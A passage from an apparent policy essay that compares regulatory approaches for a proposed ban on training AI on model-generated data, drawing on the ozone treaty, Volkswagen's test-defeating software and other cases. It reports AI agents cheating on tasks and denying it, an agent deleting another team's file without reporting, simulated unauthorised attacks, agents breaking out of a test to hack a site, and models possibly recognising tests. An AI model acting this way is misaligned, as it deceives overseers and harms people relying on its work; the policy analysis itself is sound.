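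The members also wrote the test for exemptions in 1992, more than three years before the ban on CFCs took effect in developed countries. A use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible alternative exists. The best-known example is the asthma inhaler, which used CFCs to deliver the drug. Because the test already existed, patients didn't have to wait for an exemption after the ban began. Countries applied for specific amounts, and the exemptions shrank as manufacturers developed inhalers that didn't need CFCs.

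Countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the listed substances. A UN-backed scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that, under current policies, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring stations can also detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, even though production should have been close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public.

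The list had gaps. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members did not amend the treaty to restrict HFCs until 2016. Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from farming, destroys ozone but is still not on the list.

Other factors helped the list succeed. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and the largest had begun to develop substitutes. A fund paid for developing countries to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that did not join. Without these arrangements, the list would probably have achieved much less.

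### What separated success from failure

The table compares what each rule named with what an inspector could check, and shows when officials settled exemptions for useful work.

| What the rule named | What an inspector can check | Exemptions for useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for intrusion software | What the software does, but not what programmers intended | Four years after the control |
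| Experiments likely to make three viruses more dangerous | The finished virus, but not the likely result beforehand | Case by case from the start, and by category three years later |
| A random or sequential number generator | Whether the equipment has one | From the start |
| An artificial or prerecorded voice | Call records, and sometimes the recording | From the start, with one for disability proposed 33 years later |
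| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Tonnes made and traded, and gas in the air | Three years before the main ban |

A number generator was as easy to check for as a tonne of CFC-12, so a rule needs more than a measurable target. CFC-12 itself destroys ozone, while a number generator was only one way of making unwanted calls. A manufacturer can't keep using the chemical and avoid the damage, or easily hide a large release of it. Model-generated data is not itself the harm, and a developer could easily hide the use of a large amount of it.

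A narrower list might come closer to the ozone model. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the danger lies in particular teacher models, so a regulator could test models, list the faulty ones and bar developers from training on their output. A named model is much more clearly defined than "synthetic data", and the regulator could add or remove one without rewriting the law. Developers would still have to keep honest records. The list would also have to cover descendants of listed models, since developers could otherwise avoid the ban by using a slightly altered copy. It would address inherited faults but not self-improvement.

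Revision procedures differ mainly in who can block a change. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one reluctant government can block the correction of a bad definition. Congress can change the telephone law at any time but never updated its definition of an autodialer. The ozone treaty's members can tighten a limit by majority vote, and they meet every year whether or not anyone has complained. A ban on synthetic data would need at least as much flexibility as the ozone treaty. Correcting the Wassenaar text took four years, which is longer than the period between OpenAI's first experiments with deliberative alignment and the training of GPT-6 Astra.

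The timing of exemptions matters because people stop work when they are unsure of the rules. Hewlett-Packard left the contest without waiting for a final US rule, and flu researchers received their letters before the government explained that surveillance could continue. An AI company's lawyers would probably also respond to the test clause by halting safety training until an agency confirmed it was legal.

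Past cases offer conflicting lessons on whether an exemption should depend on intent. Bratus objected that the Wassenaar definition relied on intent without saying so, while Imperiale and Casadevall thought the virus pause should have taken more account of it. Bratus meant what programmers had intended a piece of software to do, which may not be written down anywhere. A virologist who applies for a grant, by contrast, has to describe the experiment and its purpose in advance, and a panel can compare the two. Alignment training falls between these cases. A developer could file a plan before each project, but a plan for InstructGPT would have fitted both safety work and product development.

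## Technology-specific and outcome-based rules compared

A ban on model-generated data would restrict how developers train their models. Lawmakers could instead restrict what the models do. Scholars of regulation have mostly favoured rules on results, because such rules let companies look for the cheapest way to comply. But some of these rules have failed badly, for reasons that also make AI hard to test.

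### Rules on methods, results and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A technology-specific rule requires or forbids a particular way of working. An outcome-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on the pollution leaving a chimney, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, under stricter versions, follow that plan.

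US meat plants have worked under management-based rules since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets a limit at each one and records whether it meets that limit. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) explains that inspectors also test the meat for salmonella. The system therefore uses an outcome rule to check the plants' plans.

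For AI, the test clause is technology-specific. An outcome-based law might instead penalise developers whose models helped someone make a nerve agent, and a management-based law might require developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing such misuse.

An outcome rule suits an agency that can measure results cheaply. Prescribing a method works better if companies resemble each other and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules, because companies then know much more than the agency about what works. AI developers fit that description well, since their methods differ and change quickly, and an agency can't measure catastrophes that haven't happened. Under such rules, however, a company can write an excellent plan and then do whatever is cheapest. Massachusetts, for instance, requires factories that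 use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan.

### The case for naming a technique

A clear technical rule is easier to obey than an outcome rule, under which each company needs money and expertise to work out how to comply. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a 2002 workshop with officials from a dozen US agencies, where participants noted that some firms, particularly small ones, may prefer exact instructions. Some inspectors also prefer them, because checking for a piece of equipment is easier than judging whether a factory is safe.

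Timing is a more serious concern for AI. A law that penalises harm only after it occurs does little about irreversible harm, and the company responsible may be unable to pay. A rule on training applies before the model exists. Workshop participants suggested that prescribed designs might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology has proved reliable.

The test clause meets only the condition about risk. Nobody has shown how to make a model as capable as today's behave well without model-generated data, so regulators have no proven design to prescribe. The clause also forbids one method without specifying an alternative, so it gives small companies little of the guidance that makes technical rules attractive.

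Lawmakers could soften the clause by adding what the workshop called an equivalency clause, which lets a company use a different method if it shows that the results are as good. An outcome rule can also apply in advance if it requires a particular test result, as crash standards for cars do. Both approaches depend on a good test.

### How rules on results have failed

An outcome rule is attractive mainly because it lets developers replace today's methods with better ones. A law requiring the refusal training that OpenAI used before GPT-5, for example, would have hindered the switch to the better method that replaced it. However, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) finds the general case for outcome rules largely theoretical, and the 2002 workshop's organisers found no systematic study comparing the effects of outcome rules with those of other rules.

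The best-known failure of an outcome-based rule involved Volkswagen. US law limited the nitrogen oxides that diesel cars could emit, and officials relied on laboratory tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 vehicles with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University, whose 2014 analysis raised questions about emissions on the road.

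The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had dealt with the same trick before. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash describe truck engines from the 1990s whose software let them pass a laboratory test, then switched them to a dirtier, more economical setting on the open road. The trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued the engine makers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. However, the agency did not announce that it would add screening for such software to its compliance checks until September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen.

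A technology-specific rule might not have caught Volkswagen either. The cars had working emission controls, so an inspector looking for the equipment would have found it. The case is better evidence against relying on one predictable test than against outcome rules in general.

New Zealand's leaky buildings are a more complicated case. In 1991 the country replaced its detailed building codes with broad objectives. Builders began to put up Mediterranean-style houses with smooth outer panels, untreated timber frames and no gap for water to drain. When the panels leaked, the frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites estimates of 22,000 to 89,000 affected homes and a liability of NZ$11.3 billion. Many of the builders had gone out of business, so local authorities bore most of the cost until the government agreed to share it.

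The damage had several causes. Over the years, the industry made separate changes that each removed one of a house's defences against damp. Local officials and private certifiers couldn't judge whether the new panels would last, and the law did not require inspections during construction. Developers could also choose their certifier, which May says led to a "race to the bottom" in standards.

May doesn't think the outcome rule itself caused the leaks, because similar ones appeared under more prescriptive codes in Vancouver and parts of the United States, though officials there responded sooner. Zuccollo and Hensen also cite a rough calculation that the 1991 reform would have paid for itself if it had raised productivity by 1.8% a year. The 2004 replacement law was more cautious but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Under a loose safety standard,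 an AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping overlapping safeguards one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

A narrow standard can also create a new problem. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) gives the example of the first child-resistant medicine bottles, which met the standard but were so hard to open that many adults left them open, increasing the risk of poisoning. Anthropic's prototype filter could have had a similar effect. It would have passed a legal test that measured only resistance to attacks, despite its many needless refusals, and frustrated users might have switched to a model with no filter.

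### Measuring where data came from

To enforce the test clause, an inspector would have to determine whether a model helped produce the training data. Software can detect model-written text, but even a good detector makes many mistakes on a large dataset. Suppose it catches 95% of model-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. In a dataset of a million documents that people wrote without help, it would still flag about 10,000, so a flag alone would not prove a breach.

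An inspector can estimate the overall share more reliably by correcting for these errors:

> estimated model-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags 10.4% of the documents, the estimate is (10.4 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1), or 10%. This works only if the detector's error rates are the same on this dataset as on the one used to measure them, and those rates vary widely. OpenAI's 2023 detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. Other early detectors flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Newer detectors are much more accurate on long, unedited passages, but editing and paraphrasing still cause errors. If the model supplied only scores or probabilities, a detector has no text to examine.

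Estimates of how much web text is synthetic also depend on the definition. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and estimated that 74% contained some AI-written text, while 2.5% consisted entirely of it. A ban on text written "in whole or in part" by AI would cover the larger group.

Watermarks would be more reliable than detectors if every model added them. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" for the next word, and the software nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate a score:

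> z = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (½ × square root of all words)

If 140 of 200 words are green, z is about 5.7, a score that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million human-written passages. If someone then rewrites half the words without the key, the expected number of green words falls to 120 and z falls to 2.8. About one human-written passage in 400 would score that high by chance, so the watermark is no longer good evidence that a single document is machine-written.

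Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could spoil synthetic training data, because a model might learn the mark as if it were part of the content. Many marks also disappear when someone compresses, crops or converts a file. The paper discusses keeping two versions of each dataset and removing the machine-readable marks before training. Removing the marks solves the developer's problem, but it would destroy the evidence an inspector would need to enforce a ban.

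Training a model on watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in the model. In 2024, researchers at Meta detected such traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This method could help a company show that a rival had trained on its chatbot's output. It would do little to detect a developer training on data it generated itself, since the developer can switch the watermark off.

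An inspector would therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's records. These can show what text the developer had a model generate, but not whether a model wrote or edited any of the text the developer collected from the web.

### Measuring how a model behaves

An inspector enforcing an outcome rule would test the model instead. For example, one of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

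OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A behavioural test easily distinguishes the two models, but the test clause would apply equally to both if they were trained on model-generated data, as current models generally are.

Turning the test into a legal limit would be harder. Gray Swan gives a cheating rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, while InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. A 5% limit would permit both Anthropic models and ban Gemini 4 Neon, so whoever chose the 25 scenarios would strongly influence which products companies could sell. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cheating incidents if people gave the model a million similar tasks in a day.

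It's also uncertain how well such scores predict serious harm. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that they predict it "in settings where the stakes are higher". Anthropic research from August 2026 gives this some support. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour.

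Different tests can give quite different impressions of the same developer's models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the British government's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most denied it when asked. The institute used a language model to look for cheating in the records, and it treats its figures as minimum estimates because that model may miss some cases. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors did.

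Rare disasters are the hardest to test for. If a model causes serious harm once in a million tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. When a test finds no failures at all, a rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence:

> highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

A regulator would need three million clean runs to show that the rate was below one in a million, and the runs would have to resemble real use. Participants in the 2002 workshop discussed the same difficulty with nuclear accidents, which regulators have to predict rather than measure. One worried that companies would interpret their own predictions too favourably, and called this "legitimate self-delusion".

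A model might also behave well only because it recognises the test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, whereas a language model could learn to do it during training without anyone intending it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still recognise them as a test. Examining records of how people actually use the model would give better evidence, much as measuring a car's emissions on the road does, but those records would contain private conversations.

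Testing can be dangerous. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A law that required such tests would also have to require secure places to run them.

### A rule for each harm

Supporters of a ban worry about model collapse, self-improvement, hidden traits, copying and laundered data. Narrower rules could address each of these concerns, though the best kind of rule varies from one to another.

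**Model collapse** is a good fit for an outcome rule. Lawmakers could set a quality standard for important uses, such as requiring a medical model to answer questions about rare diseases as accurately as the previous version did. An ordinary exam can measure that, and the developer could meet the standard by keeping human data, filtering synthetic data or using any other method. The standard wouldn't stop unlabelled synthetic text from filling the web, so a labelling rule like Article 50(2) would also be needed.

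Self-improvement is the best argument for a technology-specific rule, because nobody would want to wait for a loss of control before setting a limit. But the rule could name automated AI research instead of model-generated data. Inspectors would check how much computing power the research used, who approved each training run and whether people could stop it. Developers could still legally have a model write refusals under human direction. A system like OpenAI's GPT-Red would be a harder case, because it invents attacks and learns from them over long periods without anyone choosing each step.

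Checks on teacher models would address hidden traits. A developer would have to audit a model and record its model family before using it to produce training data for another model. This rule combines an outcome test with management duties, but the test is still weak. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator with the best tool identified the planted fault 58% of the time. Three independent audits with that success rate would together miss about 7% of faults, but repeated audits with one tool will probably keep missing the same ones. The rule would also need an exception for models like GPT-Red that developers train to write harmful text, because an ordinary audit would reject them.

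Contract and trade-secret law can address unauthorized copying, so a ban on synthetic data would add little. A company that uses thousands of fake accounts already breaks the provider's terms, and the hard part is identifying the company and enforcing a judgment abroad.

**Laundered data** also calls for an outcome-based rule. Under European privacy law, the test is whether someone could realistically identify a person from the synthetic records, whatever method produced them. For novels, a court can compare the new text with the original. Both tests work better if the company whose model generated the synthetic data kept a record of the model's training data, so provenance would still matter as evidence.

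The table shows how each rule would affect the main alignment methods.

| Rule | RLHF | Constitutional AI | Model-written attacks | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test clause | Forbidden, even with human judges | Forbidden | Legal for testing, forbidden for training | Forbidden, though probabilities are arguable |
| Quality standard | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal, if the student keeps enough rare knowledge |
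| Limit on automated research | Legal if people direct it | Legal if people direct it | Long unsupervised training might count towards the limit | Legal if people direct it |
| Checks on teacher models | Audit of the reward model | Audit of the model that revises and ranks | Needs an exception for hostile attackers | Audit of the teacher |
| Contract and trade-secret law | No effect on a developer's own models | No effect on a developer's own models | Permission needed to train on a rival's answers | Permission needed for a rival's model |
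| Privacy law | Limits on users' conversations as prompts | Little effect | Little effect | Limits on output that identifies people |

Supporters of a ban could fairly object that five rules would need more officials than one and would leave gaps between them. Of the five, only the limit on automated research would slow AI much, so someone who wants a general slowdown would find the rest inadequate and would have reason to limit computing power or pause development directly. The test clause would also slow development, but it would stop most alignment training too.

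### Current law and the 2026 drafts

Current AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information or make plans. California's AB 2013 and the EU's training-data summary requirement are disclosure rules. Coglianese and Lazer would call such rules a simple kind of management-based regulation if they were meant to change how companies behave, but California's was meant mainly to inform consumers. California's transparency law for frontier models and New York's amended RAISE Act are more clearly management-based, because they require the largest developers to publish their plans for controlling catastrophic risks.

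Article 50(2) is closer to an outcome rule. A provider can choose how to mark its content, as long as the marks are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Schmitt and colleagues object that the law doesn't define any of these words in practical terms, so a company can't tell from the text whether its watermark is good enough. A broad outcome rule can therefore be as unclear as a poor definition of synthetic data.

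The proposed limits on self-improvement are mostly technology-specific. They include the caps and waiting period in California's SB 27, the moratorium in SB 11, and the federal bans planned by Casar and Khanna. The larger Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harder to classify. It resembles an outcome-based rule because it restricts what a system can do rather than how developers train it. But it would apply before any harm occurred, and no one can measure whether something "could lead to" superintelligence.

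The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most detailed management-based proposal. It would apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

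These duties don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the training data, so every alignment method in the table would remain legal. A developer would have to assess a model's dangers before release and explain how it manages the risks of using the model internally. If synthetic data created a danger, the developer's plan should address it.

Licensed outside auditors would judge whether the plan was adequate, but the draft's standard is very loose. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Nobody can currently estimate these probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart.

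The draft's success would therefore depend heavily on its auditors, as New Zealand's reform depended on its building certifiers. A federal center would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and could revoke their licences. Even so, good paperwork and regular oversight don't guarantee good results. May describes a ConAgra plant that had repeated problems for well over a year under the management-based rules for meat before the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef. The draft would also close the center after three years unless Congress extended it, but New Zealand's leaks took about a decade to become a national crisis.
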